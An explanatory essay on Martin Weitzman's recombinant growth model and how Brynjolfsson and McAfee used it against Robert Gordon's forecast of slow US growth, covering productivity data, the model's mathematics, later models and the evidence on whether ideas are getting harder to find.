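# Weitzman's recombinant growth model and its use against Robert Gordon's growth forecast

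## Gordon's forecast of slow growth and the reply in The Second Machine Age

Recombinant growth is economic growth from new ideas made by combining existing ones. In 1998, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published a mathematical model of it, in which possible combinations multiply so fast that an economy eventually has more than it can ever try. Growth theorists made little use of the model, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl noted in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019). It reached a wider public in 2014, when Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, used it in their book *The Second Machine Age* to answer Robert Gordon. Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University, argued that the United States had already received the gains from its greatest inventions and that its growth would stay slow for decades.

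The optimists and pessimists argue from different kinds of evidence. Agrawal and colleagues place Weitzman, Brynjolfsson and McAfee among the optimists, who point to the growing number of possible combinations. They call the pessimists' case primarily empirical, because it rests on the slowdown in growth at the technological frontier. Both observations can be true, since productivity can grow slowly for forty years while a vast number of combinations remain untried.

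### What Gordon measures

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise because workers have more schooling, because they have more equipment to work with (capital deepening), or because total factor productivity (TFP) rises. TFP is output per unit of all inputs combined. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they estimate its growth as what remains after subtracting the contributions of schooling and equipment. This remainder reflects better business processes as well as better technology, as Fortune (2016) explained in an article on Gordon's work. Gordon treats TFP as the best available proxy for innovation.

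In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), Gordon summarised his book of the same year, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Labour productivity grew by 2.82 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, more than a full point faster than in the thirty years before or the forty-four years after. Schooling and capital deepening contributed about the same amount in all three periods, so on his accounting the whole difference lies in TFP. A good deal hangs on this step, because it is his reason for blaming innovation, and not weak investment or poor schools, for the break around 1970. The book gives the following TFP figures, which Agrawal and colleagues quote:

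| Period | US TFP growth, per cent a year | What Gordon thinks lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.89 | Electricity, the combustion engine and their offshoots spread through the economy |
| 1970–94 | 0.57 | Those gains ran down |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 | Firms went over to networked computers and the web |
| 2004–14 | 0.40 | The computer boom faded |

Since 1970, total factor productivity has grown at about a third of its earlier rate. Gordon wrote in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* (2016) that his book was mainly meant to explain that ratio, whereas Sichel's review had concentrated on the future. A column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution cites the book's calculation that GDP per head in 2014 would have been $97,300 instead of $50,600 if growth had kept to its 1920–70 pace. The growth rates for output per person that Gordon published in *Declining American economic growth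 despite ongoing innovation* (2018) imply a smaller gap, with a counterfactual of roughly $77,000, still about 50% more than the actual figure.

### Gains that come only once

Gordon begins *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) by arguing from history that nothing guarantees growth will go on forever, since there was almost none before 1750. He divides the period since then into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam, cotton spinning and railways. The second brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing, and its central inventions date from 1870 to 1900. The third brought computers and the internet. Each begins with a few discrete inventions, and people then spend decades on follow-up improvements until they have used up the original idea's potential.

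Many of the gains from the second revolution could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of the horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have since become slightly slower to save fuel. Indoor temperature settled at a comfortable 72 degrees Fahrenheit year-round. The United States went from three-quarters rural to four-fifths urban. A survey from the 1880s found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water, labour that running water could eliminate only once. Gordon argues that by about 1970 Americans had put the main ideas to use and only second-round improvements remained, such as replacing window air conditioners with central air conditioning.

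Computers should have become the next source of growth, and for a while they did. Telephone companies were already printing bills from punch cards in 1960, and airlines had computerised reservations in the 1970s, but computers were then too small a part of the country's capital to show up in the national figures. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.4 per cent a year in 1972–96 to 2.5 per cent in 1996–2004, then fell to 1.3 per cent in 2004–12. The revival lasted eight years, compared with eighty-one for the second industrial revolution. Gordon calculated that an hour of work produced $53.90 of output in 2012, compared with $49.60 if the 1972–96 trend had continued and $83.20 if the 1948–72 trend had. The computer boom therefore made up only about 13 per cent of the output per hour lost to the slowdown after 1972.

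Gordon argues that the boom was short because offices, shops and banks switched to digital methods once and then changed little. The office of 2005 had flat screens and the web, and he thought the office of 2015 closely resembled it. After about 2000, inventive effort went largely into smaller and smarter devices for entertainment and communication. To illustrate this, he asked audiences to choose between keeping the electronics of 2002 along with running water and indoor toilets, or having everything invented since, including Facebook and the iPad, but carrying water in and waste out by hand. Audiences laughed because they would obviously keep the plumbing.

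The choice is much less decisive than the laughter suggests. It compares one of the most valuable inventions in history, improved over a century, with ten years' worth of gadgets. It also measures how much people would hate to lose something they have, which tells us little about the size of the next gain. The list of one-time changes shows that America can't urbanise twice, but it can't rule out an equally large change in medicine, say, or in research itself, and Gordon warned his readers against the "trap" of predicting an end to innovation. His case depends mainly on the productivity record.

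One objection to the record is that GDP misses much of what digital technology gives people, especially free services. Gordon accepts this but replies that GDP missed more before 1970. The statistics left out most of the value of clean water, indoor bathrooms, and a fall in infant mortality from 22 per cent in 1890 to under 1 per cent after 1950. The consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936. If the errors were larger in the earlier period, correcting them would make the slowdown look worse.

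### The headwinds

Gordon also made a second argument, which readers often confuse with the one about inventions. He listed six "headwinds" that would slow the growth of ordinary incomes whatever happened to innovation: the retirement of the baby-boom generation, a plateau in educational attainment, rising inequality, competition from cheaper foreign labour, the cost of dealing with energy and climate, and household and government debt. In what he called an exercise in subtraction, he started with growth in output per person of 1.8 per cent a year, the pace of the two decades before 2007, which assumes that innovation continues as before. Retirement lowered this to 1.6 and education to 1.4. Inequality lowered it to 0.9 for the bottom 99 per cent of earners, globalisation to 0.7, energy taxes to 0.5 and debt to 0.2. He admitted choosing the last figure for shock value, because it matches British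 growth between 1300 and 1700.

In February 2014 Gordon published a second working paper, *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, in which he cut the headwinds to four by dropping globalisation and energy, and forecast labour productivity growth of 1.3 per cent a year. For his 2016 forecast, he averaged productivity growth over 1970–94 and 2004–15 to get 1.38 per cent, then subtracted 0.18 percentage points for education to get 1.20 per cent a year for 2015–40. He forecast that ageing would lower growth in output per person to 0.80 per cent, and that inequality and debt would lower growth in the median person's disposable income to 0.3 per cent.

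Only the education adjustment affects productivity, so a theory of where ideas come from has little bearing on the others. The choice of base years matters more for the dispute. Gordon left out 1994–2004, when productivity grew by 2.26 per cent a year, because he thought a decade like it was unlikely to recur. Including those years would raise the baseline from 1.38 to about 1.6 per cent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected computers to produce several more such decades, so they had reason to reject the exclusion.

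### Fruit or building blocks

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply in the fifth chapter of *The Second Machine Age*, "Innovation: Declining or Recombining?" They agree with Gordon that living standards depend on innovation in the long run, and that the biggest advances come from general purpose technologies. A general purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions; electricity is the standard example. They count digital technology as another. Gordon could accept that label without changing his forecast, because he argues that the productivity gains from digital technology ran out quickly.

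Brynjolfsson and McAfee say that Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen treat innovation like fruit. In this view, people eat what one tree bears, and growth then slows until somebody finds another tree. Brynjolfsson and McAfee instead propose thinking of innovations as building blocks, which remain available after use and can each be combined with all the others. Their example from science is the polymerase chain reaction, the method for copying DNA that won Kary Mullis a Nobel Prize in 1993. Mullis recalled that he had nearly dismissed the idea as too easy, since other people had already carried out every step in it.

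*The Second Machine Age* then turns to Paul Romer, the economist who did most to bring ideas into growth theory. Romer argues that possibilities multiply rather than merely add up. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Most combinations will be worthless, but in a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote, Romer observes that there are so many that an "extremely small fraction" of valuable ones would be enough to sustain growth.

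Brynjolfsson and McAfee treat digital networks as more than another building block. They compare them with writing and printing, because networks help people find and recombine ideas of every kind. Software is cheap to copy and easy to combine with other software, and a person with an idea can reach components and collaborators anywhere. If they are right, the computer's effect on growth should build over time, whereas Gordon has it fading after 2004. They also don't need to name the next great invention. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had taken the more common approach of listing things Gordon had missed, each of which is open to dispute. His list, in a response quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Is innovation exploding or expiring?* (2014), included big data, cheap AI and personal work robots.

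Brynjolfsson and McAfee use Weitzman's model to explain why growth has been slow even though the possible combinations of ideas keep multiplying. In the model, an untested combination is a seed idea, and turning it into something usable takes costly work, which this report calls processing. A shortage of seed ideas can limit growth early in an economy's history, but later there are far more than anyone can process, and processing becomes the limit. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer the question in Gordon's title, on behalf of Weitzman and Romer, with "Not a chance", and argue that growth is slow because we can't process new ideas fast enough. They recommend putting more people and more powerful computers to work on processing.

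This changes what the two sides disagree about. Gordon had already noticed something very like a processing problem in drug research. He wrote in 2012 that many candidates fail and that the cost of experimentation per successful drug was rising fast. He took this as a sign of diminishing returns, while in Weitzman's terms it is a sign that testing has become expensive. Unless testing becomes cheaper, both descriptions imply much the same results for patients waiting for drugs and for measured TFP.

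### Waze

The Second Machine Age illustrates recombination with Waze, a navigation app from an Israeli start-up. Its makers found a new way to combine a phone that could locate itself by satellite, a mobile data connection, a digital road map and a social network, none of which they had invented. Each driver's phone reported its position and speed, Waze's servers pooled the reports to estimate traffic, and the app sent every driver along the fastest route. Users reported what the phones could not detect, such as accidents and police cars. Ordinary satellite navigation devices had maps of the roads but no information about current conditions on them. Waze had both, and its service improved with every driver who joined.

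Google bought Waze in June 2013 for about $1 billion, kept it running as a separate app, and in late 2022 merged its staff into the division that makes Google Maps. Waze is a good illustration of the building-block idea because it combined familiar parts into a useful product that could not have existed before smartphones were common.

Waze is weak evidence about national productivity. Most of the benefit goes to people driving to work or to the shops. That time does not count as hours worked and the app is free, so a shorter commute does not change output per hour. The statistics can capture gains to delivery firms and taxi drivers, but these are a small part of the economy. Google bought Waze for about 1/17,000 of American GDP that year. That was a one-off payment for all the profits Google hoped for, which may be well below what the app was worth to drivers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee chose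 Waze because it had worked, so the example also does not show how many other combinations people tried and abandoned, or what those attempts cost. Gordon would presumably group Waze with the gadgets in his second option.

### Can crowds and computers test ideas faster?

The rest of the chapter offers evidence that processing can speed up. The best evidence comes from Innocentive, a website where companies post scientific problems that their own laboratories could not solve and offer prizes for solutions. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 of these problems and found that outsiders had solved 49, or just under 30 per cent. Solvers were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field. This fits the recombinant model, since a physicist may be able to solve a chemist's problem with a method that is routine in physics.

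The result is real but narrower than the chapter's argument requires. The companies had already decided which problems were worth solving and had described them precisely enough for outsiders to attempt. They still had to turn each answer into a product. The crowd, like the companies, also failed to solve 117 of the problems.

Kaggle runs contests in which data analysts compete to make the most accurate predictions from a company's data. In the chapter's example, the insurer Allstate asked entrants to predict injury claims from the characteristics of vehicles, and within about three months the winner had beaten the company's baseline by more than 270 per cent on the contest's scoring measure. A computer can score an entry against known outcomes in moments, but few combinations of ideas outside software can be tested this way.

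Affinnova worked on consumer products. Its software generated many combinations of features such as bottle shape and label, showed a selection to panels of shoppers, and bred new versions from the ones they preferred. Of the four companies, it comes closest to processing seed ideas in Weitzman's sense, because people and computers together sifted a space of combinations too large to test one by one. The stakes seem to have been low, though. The brewer Carlsberg, for example, used the software to redesign the packaging of a Belgian abbey beer.

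Quirky went furthest towards handing the whole job to a crowd. Members of the public submitted ideas for household products, voted on them, and suggested names and prices. Quirky engineered, manufactured and distributed the winners, and shared part of the revenue with everyone who had helped. Brynjolfsson and McAfee presented it as a promising model, but it filed for bankruptcy in September 2015. The crowd had made it cheap to collect and rank ideas, but engineering, tooling and unsold stock cost as much as before, and Quirky was paying for them across a long list of products, many of which sold poorly. One bankruptcy proves little about innovation in general, but it does show that the cost of processing ideas can lie in making and selling the products, and involving more people did not reduce that cost here.

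### Gordon's answer to the optimists

Gordon responds most directly in his February 2014 paper. He argues that he does not need to forecast a slowdown in innovation because it already happened four decades earlier. He assumes that innovation will continue at the pace it has kept since the early 1970s, and he is somewhat sceptical of the technologies that optimists mention most, such as small robots, 3-D printing, big data and driverless cars.

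Gordon has kept to that position since. In 2016 he wrote that his 1.20 per cent forecast would leave labour productivity in 2040 about 35 per cent above its 2015 level, and that he expected robotics, artificial intelligence and driverless vehicles to supply the gain. In 2018 he argued that the digital revolution had matured, so that continuing innovation did less for productivity than it had in 1996–2006. He repeated that he did not think everything useful had already been invented. He also pointed to the paradox that the number of patents had been rising while productivity grew more slowly than in any decade of recorded American history.

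To refute Gordon, an optimist therefore has to show that recombination will lift productivity growth clearly above its usual rate since 1970. Showing that innovation continues, or that Waze is ingenious, is not enough, because his forecast already allows for a steady supply of such innovations.

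## How Weitzman's model works

Any growth model based on ideas needs a knowledge production function, a formula for how many new ideas come from a given research effort and stock of knowledge. In 1990 Romer assumed that each researcher's output of new ideas rises in proportion to the number of ideas already known. Growth would fade away if this link were slightly weaker and accelerate without limit if it were slightly stronger. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, point out that the other standard models of the period also obtained steady growth by restricting this formula. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, tried to derive the formula from an account of where ideas come from.

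Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that breeds better plants by crossing the varieties it already has. Pollinating two plants is quick, but the station then has to grow the offspring to find out whether it is any good. If it is, the station adds it to the breeding stock and can cross it with all the other varieties.

Weitzman's industrial example is Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which the economist Matt Clancy retells in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before one worked. Other people could then use the working bulb as a component in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

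### Counting the combinations

Suppose an economy has A usable ideas. Each can pair with A − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

C₂(A) = A(A − 1)/2

Researchers have already tried the older pairs. The seed ideas of any period, which Weitzman writes as H, are the pairs that have become possible since the period before:

H = C₂(A now) − C₂(A one period ago)

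The number of new seed ideas, H, grows much faster than the stock of knowledge, A. If A grows by 2 per cent a year, an economy with 1,000 ideas gains 20 in a year. Each of the 20 can pair with about 1,000 others, which makes roughly 20,000 seed ideas. An economy with 10,000 ideas and the same growth rate gains 200, and has about 2 million seed ideas to test. Ten times the knowledge gives a hundred times as many seed ideas. If inventors combined three ideas at a time instead of two, ten times the knowledge would give a thousand times as many.

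If a fixed fraction of seed ideas turned out usable and testing cost nothing, the growth rate would keep rising. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) says that Weitzman proved this as a lemma. No economy's growth rate has kept rising for long, so something must hold growth back.

### Paying for the tests

In the model, that something is the cost of processing. The economy spends a share s of its output Y on research and spreads the money evenly over the seed ideas, so each gets sY/H. The success function π gives the probability that a seed idea becomes usable at that level of spending. The number of new usable ideas in a period is therefore the number of seed ideas times the probability that each one works:

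ΔA = H × π(sY/H)

A seed idea has no chance of success without money. More money improves its chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. All seed ideas look alike before testing, so under these assumptions it makes sense to spread the budget evenly among them. The model is a crude description of laboratory research, where most of the skill lies in knowing which combinations not to test.

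Research thus has two inputs, seed ideas and money, and Privileggi notes that doubling both doubles the number of usable ideas. But the number of seed ideas grows faster than the research budget. Output can't outgrow knowledge in the long run, because the number of workers is fixed and adding machines without new ideas brings diminishing returns. When knowledge has grown tenfold, the research budget has also grown about tenfold, but the number of seed ideas has grown a hundredfold, so each seed idea gets about a tenth as much money as before.

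As spending per seed idea shrinks towards zero, only the start of the success function matters, and close to zero any smooth curve looks like a straight line. Its slope there is π′(0), so the chance of success is about π′(0) times the spending. Putting that into the formula gives

ΔA ≈ H × π′(0) × sY/H = sY × π′(0)

H appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the research budget multiplied by π′(0), the number of usable ideas that a dollar buys when researchers spread their money very thinly. If a usable idea costs $100 million at that point, a budget of $700 billion buys 7,000 of them, whether a billion or a trillion combinations are available.

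Tsur and Zemel restate the model in continuous time, which makes it easier to see how soon this happens. In their version, each new idea opens up about A new pairs, and on average one of those pairs becomes a usable idea. The success rate per combination is therefore about 1/A, and it keeps falling even while growth is steady. The cost of a usable idea also falls, from a high level when there are few pairs to spread the money over towards a floor of 1/π′(0).

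How fast the cost of a usable idea falls depends on the success function. A simple example is π(x) = bx/(1 + bx), where x is spending per seed idea and b is a constant. With ten ideas in the economy, a usable idea costs about 12 per cent more than the floor, and with a hundred it costs 1 per cent more. With this function, a shortage of combinations stops mattering long before an economy has anything like modern technology.

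The cancellation depends on π′(0) being finite, which Privileggi states as an assumption. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of spending, the first cent spent on any seed idea would be enormously productive, extra combinations would always be worth having, and growth would explode. Research seems unlikely to work that way. Real tests usually depart from the assumption in the opposite direction, since nobody learns anything from the first hundred dollars of a clinical trial. Weitzman's result still holds when each test has a minimum cost, because researchers would fund some seed ideas fully and ignore the rest, and the number of usable ideas would still be proportional to the budget.

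### The long-run growth rate

Weitzman relates ideas to output with a conventional production function, Y = F(K, AL). Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A represents ideas, which multiply the effectiveness of every worker. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both K and AL doubles output.

Suppose the economy has settled down so that output, capital and ideas all grow at the same rate g. Capital grows by gK a year, which must equal the share of output invested in it, s_K × Y. Ideas grow by gA a year, which must equal sY × π′(0). Solving these for K and A and putting the results back into F makes Y cancel, and leaves

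g = F(s_K, s × L × π′(0))

Tsur and Zemel identify this as Weitzman's general result for long-run growth. Neither the stock of ideas nor the number of combinations appears in it. Four things do:

- **s_K**, the share of output invested in capital. Workers need equipment to make use of new ideas, and a better-equipped economy also produces more output from which to pay for research.
- **s**, the share of output spent on processing seed ideas.
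- **π′(0)**, the usable ideas obtained per dollar. Cheaper or better testing raises it.
- **L**, the number of workers. One idea can make every worker more productive, so a larger workforce earns more from it and can pay for more research.

The size of each effect depends on F. In the common Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of one third on capital, doubling any one of π′(0), s or L raises the growth rate by about 59 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to 3.2. Doubling s_K raises it by about 26 per cent. These changes are permanent, so even a modest improvement in testing compounds into a very large difference after a century.

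The effect of L, the workforce, is the oddest part of the formula. The formula implies that a country with twice the workforce would grow faster for ever, and that the growth rate would rise without limit if the workforce kept growing. Tsur and Zemel avoid the second problem by holding labour constant.

### A worked example

Clancy illustrates the model with an economy that starts with 100 ideas, in which 1 per cent of new pairs are usable and each test costs $1 million. The table follows his example, rounding down to whole ideas.

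| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Usable ideas among them | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.57 million | 15,720 | $1.57 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.53 million | $153 trillion |

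The stock grows by 49 per cent in the first round, 40 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. Growth dips in the second round because all the pairs count as new in the first. Over the next three rounds, growth rises to 89 per cent, 214 per cent and 840 per cent.

American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, enough for at most 21 million tests if the country did nothing else. Round 6 would take less than a tenth of that output, but in round 7 the country could test only about one pair in seven. From then on, the size of the budget determines how many ideas it gets. A more realistic budget is 3.5 per cent of output, roughly what the United States spends on research and development. That would pay for 735,000 tests, so the country would run short in round 6, only one round earlier.

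Cheaper tests delay the limit by surprisingly little. If each test cost $1,000 instead of $1 million, the whole economy could pay for 21 billion of them, easily enough to test every new pair in round 7. Round 8 would then bring about 1.2 trillion new pairs, far more than it could test. The thousandfold fall in cost therefore adds only one round of unrestricted growth. Its lasting benefit comes once the budget is the limit, when the same money yields a thousand times as many usable ideas.

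The growth rates in the table are far too high for any real economy, and Clancy chose the numbers only to make the switch visible. But the pattern of very slow growth followed by a rapid take-off resembles estimates of output per person over the past two thousand years, as Weitzman remarked in passing. In a 2019 working paper that Clancy describes, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman modelled people combining objects at random and keeping whatever proved useful, and found the same slow start and sudden acceleration. They concluded that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere eventually, but did not claim to explain why it happened in Britain. The resemblance is weak evidence for any particular model, because many self-reinforcing processes produce a curve of this shape.

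### The footnote about the solar system

In a footnote to *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee say that 52 seed ideas would have more possible combinations than the solar system has atoms. They use "seed ideas" to mean the knowledge an economy already has, whereas Weitzman uses the term for untested combinations.

The arithmetic is also wrong for combinations in the ordinary sense. The solar system has roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, while 52 ideas make 1,326 pairs. Counting combinations of every size, from none of the ideas to all 52, gives 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which is still too small by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. Only the number of ways to arrange all 52 in order, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, exceeds the number of atoms. The footnote may derive from the well-known fact about how many ways a pack of 52 cards can be shuffled.

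The error is easy to correct by counting combinations of any size, which outnumber the atoms in the solar system once there are 190 ideas. Clancy calculates that 266 ideas are enough to match the atoms in the observable universe. The error doesn't affect the model's long-run growth rate, which doesn't depend on the number of combinations.

### Economies that never take off

Weitzman took the shares of output going to research and capital as given. Tsur and Zemel asked what shares a well-informed government would choose if it paid for research out of taxes and gave the results away. In the long run it would choose constant shares, which supports Weitzman's simplification, but before then its choices might be extreme. A country with a lot of capital and few ideas should put its whole income into research for a time and live by running down its capital, while a country with too little capital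 should do no research until it has built up more.

In Weitzman's model, some countries never reach the point where research is worthwhile. The government compares the return on another machine with the return on another idea. When a country has few ideas, it has few pairs of ideas to spread research money over, so each new idea is expensive and machines are the better investment. The country adds machines until their return falls to the rate at which its people discount the future, and then it has no reason to save any more. If research is still not worthwhile by then, growth stops for good. A country that began with the same ideas but more capital could have reached the point where research is worthwhile and kept growing.

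Tsur and Zemel distinguish this trap from a more basic failure, in which the long-run return on investment is below the discount rate however much capital the country has. They suggest corruption, excessive bureaucracy, insecure property rights and an inability to use research effectively as possible causes. Outside capital can get a country out of the trap but can't fix the more basic failure, which requires institutional change. Because the trap depends on new ideas being unusually expensive when there are few of them, it can hardly apply to a country at the technological frontier.

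Their formulas also give a rough check on how literally to take the model. Suppose capital earns 6 per cent, people discount the future at 2 per cent a year, and they dislike uneven consumption enough to make long-run growth 2 per cent. With the same Cobb-Douglas function as before, the best policy is to spend about 22 per cent of income on research and 11 per cent on new capital. The research figure is about six times what the United States spends. Part of the gap may come from education and engineering work that official research statistics omit, and part from the model's assumption that capital never wears out. Even so, the model is better suited to showing what growth depends on than to predicting its rate.

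### If ideas get harder or easier to combine

Steady growth also requires the success function to stay the same as knowledge accumulates. In the worked example, this means assuming that 1 per cent of pairs are usable whether the economy has a hundred ideas or a million. Clancy calls this a "buried assumption", and the arithmetic of combinations does not guarantee it. Combining two ideas could become harder when each is an elaborate combination of earlier ones, or easier if people invent better ways of finding the combinations that work.

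Weitzman considered both possibilities. If combining ideas gets progressively harder, and ideas matter enough to production, growth can stop. If it gets progressively easier, growth can accelerate until output becomes infinite in a finite time. With the production function used above, growth stays constant only if the cost of a usable idea stays constant as knowledge accumulates. If that cost keeps rising, however slowly, the growth rate falls towards zero, although output itself can go on rising. If the cost keeps falling for ever, growth explodes.

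Romer's model has a similar knife-edge. Weitzman explained why an economy should not run out of things to try, which Romer had assumed, but he still needed the cost of a usable idea to settle at a constant level for growth to be steady. Charles Jones later obtained steady growth by instead letting ideas vary in quality. Weitzman showed what would follow if the cost rose, fell or stayed constant, but data on research are needed to determine which of these happens in a real economy.

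## Whether the model answers Gordon, and what the record shows

Weitzman's model has little bearing on Gordon's claim that recent inventions raised output less than earlier ones did. The model counts every usable idea as one unit, so a better bottle label adds as much to the knowledge stock as the electric motor does.

In the model, later ideas do add less in percentage terms. One more idea makes each worker 0.1 per cent more effective in an economy with 1,000 ideas, but only 0.01 per cent more effective in one with 10,000. Growth stays steady because the richer economy can pay for ten times as many new ideas. It can do so only if the average new idea adds the same absolute amount as before and costs no more. Gordon disputes the value of recent ideas, and his drug example suggests that costs are rising too.

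The model also explains the slowdown less well than Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest. Weitzman's economy normally has a shortage of processing capacity in the long run, and it then grows at a constant rate, so the shortage alone can't explain why growth fell after 1970. The American workforce was about twice as large on average after 1970 as in the half-century before, and research took a larger share of output. In the model both changes raise growth, yet labour productivity growth fell by about two-fifths. If capital has a weight of one third and the investment share didn't change, the yield of a research dollar must have fallen by more than three-quarters to outweigh the larger workforce, and by even more to outweigh the larger research share as well. "We can't process ideas fast enough" then means that research money buys much less than it used to, which is close to what Gordon thought.

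### When some ideas are better than others

When Romer described the huge number of possible combinations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021; journal version 2023) builds a model around that objection. It treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, and assumes that the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

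Let K be the number of recipes that researchers have evaluated, Z the productivity of the best one, and F̄(Z) the probability that a new recipe would beat it. Jones proves that K × F̄(Z) stays around one as K grows. After a million tries, for example, the best recipe is roughly a one-in-a-million recipe. How fast productivity rises therefore depends on how quickly recipes become rarer as their productivity increases.

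Suppose each extra point of productivity makes a recipe ten times rarer. The best recipe from a thousand tries will then be worth about 3 points, the best from a million about 6, and the best from a billion about 9. If the number of tries grows by a constant percentage a year, productivity rises by the same number of points every year, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

Combinations can sustain growth here because they multiply much faster than the ingredients do. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2ᴺ recipes. Every added ingredient doubles that number and raises the best recipe by about 0.3 points. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity. Growth is steady because the exponential increase in recipes is offset by the exponentially increasing rarity of better ones.

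Jones's result gives combinations a substantial role in setting the growth rate. He had found it "disappointing and puzzling" that they have almost none in Weitzman's model. But his result requires researchers to evaluate every recipe that the existing ingredients can make. Fifty ingredients make about 1.1 quadrillion recipes, and testing them at a dollar each would cost roughly ten times the world's annual output. At 1,000 ingredients, 2 per cent growth adds twenty ingredients in a year, which multiplies the number of recipes by about a million. No research budget can grow that fast, so researchers would have to dismiss almost all the recipes at almost no cost. Experts already dismiss some this way, as a chef can reject chicken ice cream without making it, and AI may dismiss more.

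If every recipe instead costs money to test, as in Weitzman's model, the number of tests can't grow faster than the budget. If good recipes also become rarer as quickly as Jones assumes, growth fades, roughly as Gordon forecasts.

That conclusion depends on how rare the best ideas are. Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that growth can continue with ordinary exponential growth in the number of tries if ideas follow a Pareto distribution, in which doubling a recipe's productivity makes it rarer by only a fixed factor. Jones points out that Kortum's theory implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each large, while his own implies a rising flow of small ones. Jones counts the sharp rise in annual patents and academic publications as evidence for his theory. This support is modest, because patent counts also respond to changes in law and business strategy. The rise also fits Gordon's view, since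 he had remarked that patents had increased while growth slowed.

### Does research yield less than it used to?

In Weitzman's model, the cost of a usable idea levels off at a minimum, so research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of research effort, should hold steady in the long run. To check this, economists have to measure effort as research spending divided by wages. The research budget and wages grow together in the model, so the budget pays for the same number of researchers every year, and they produce the same percentage growth.

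Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made this calculation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and divided the growth rate by that number. For the United States as a whole, they found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is growth of 35 per cent a year. According to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), keeping that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

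Chips alone would be weak evidence against Weitzman's model, because one product can approach its physical limits while inventors move on to others. The figure for the whole economy is stronger evidence because it includes growth from new fields. According to a summary in the magazine Asterisk, research effort has risen twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

The main reply is that Bloom and his co-authors infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth back looks like a shortage of ideas. If plant breeders produce better seeds but farmers don't buy them, crop yields stagnate and the breeders appear unproductive. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using census records of American firms linked to their patent filings. Asterisk reports that the average firm's ratio of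 patents to research spending was 50 per cent higher than in 1977. The data are too noisy to establish a rise, but they show no sign of the steep fall we would expect if Bloom and his co-authors were right.

To check whether the additional patents were trivial, Fort and her colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms obtained three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, yet the stock market's valuation of the average patent had fallen. The article in Asterisk attributes this to markets that reward innovation less than they once did. It cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity had grown about as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones.

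The patent evidence is a good reason to doubt that inventors have become less inventive, but a weaker reason to doubt Gordon's forecast. A patent can inspire many later patents without adding much to output, and market value would also fall if new inventions were worth less. The evidence doesn't help Brynjolfsson and McAfee much either. If good ideas are plentiful but don't reach customers, having more people and computers test ideas will not raise growth much. Their diagnosis holds only if "processing" covers everything needed to bring an idea into wide use, including competition between firms, which Weitzman's model leaves out.

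### Recombination in allergy drugs

In most of this argument, recombination is a metaphor. In *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, measured it in chemistry, where the parts can be identified. He used a standard algorithm to split patented small-molecule allergy drugs into their functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. He classed a drug as novel if it contained a group found in no earlier drug in the data, and as a recombination if it combined known groups for the first time.

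Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were recombinations and 13 per cent were novel, and the novel share declined over time. For 35 per cent of new drugs, the firm combined groups it had already used. For another 44 per cent, it used at least one group that it had not used before but another firm had pioneered. When Teng fitted a growth model to the data and then removed recombination from it, growth fell by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero, because new groups became ever harder to find.

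This is good evidence that Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe invention correctly, at least in one part of one industry. The high share of recombinations is partly due to the method, since chemists build all such molecules from a limited range of groups. Teng's data also include candidates at every stage from preclinical research onwards, many of which never reached patients.

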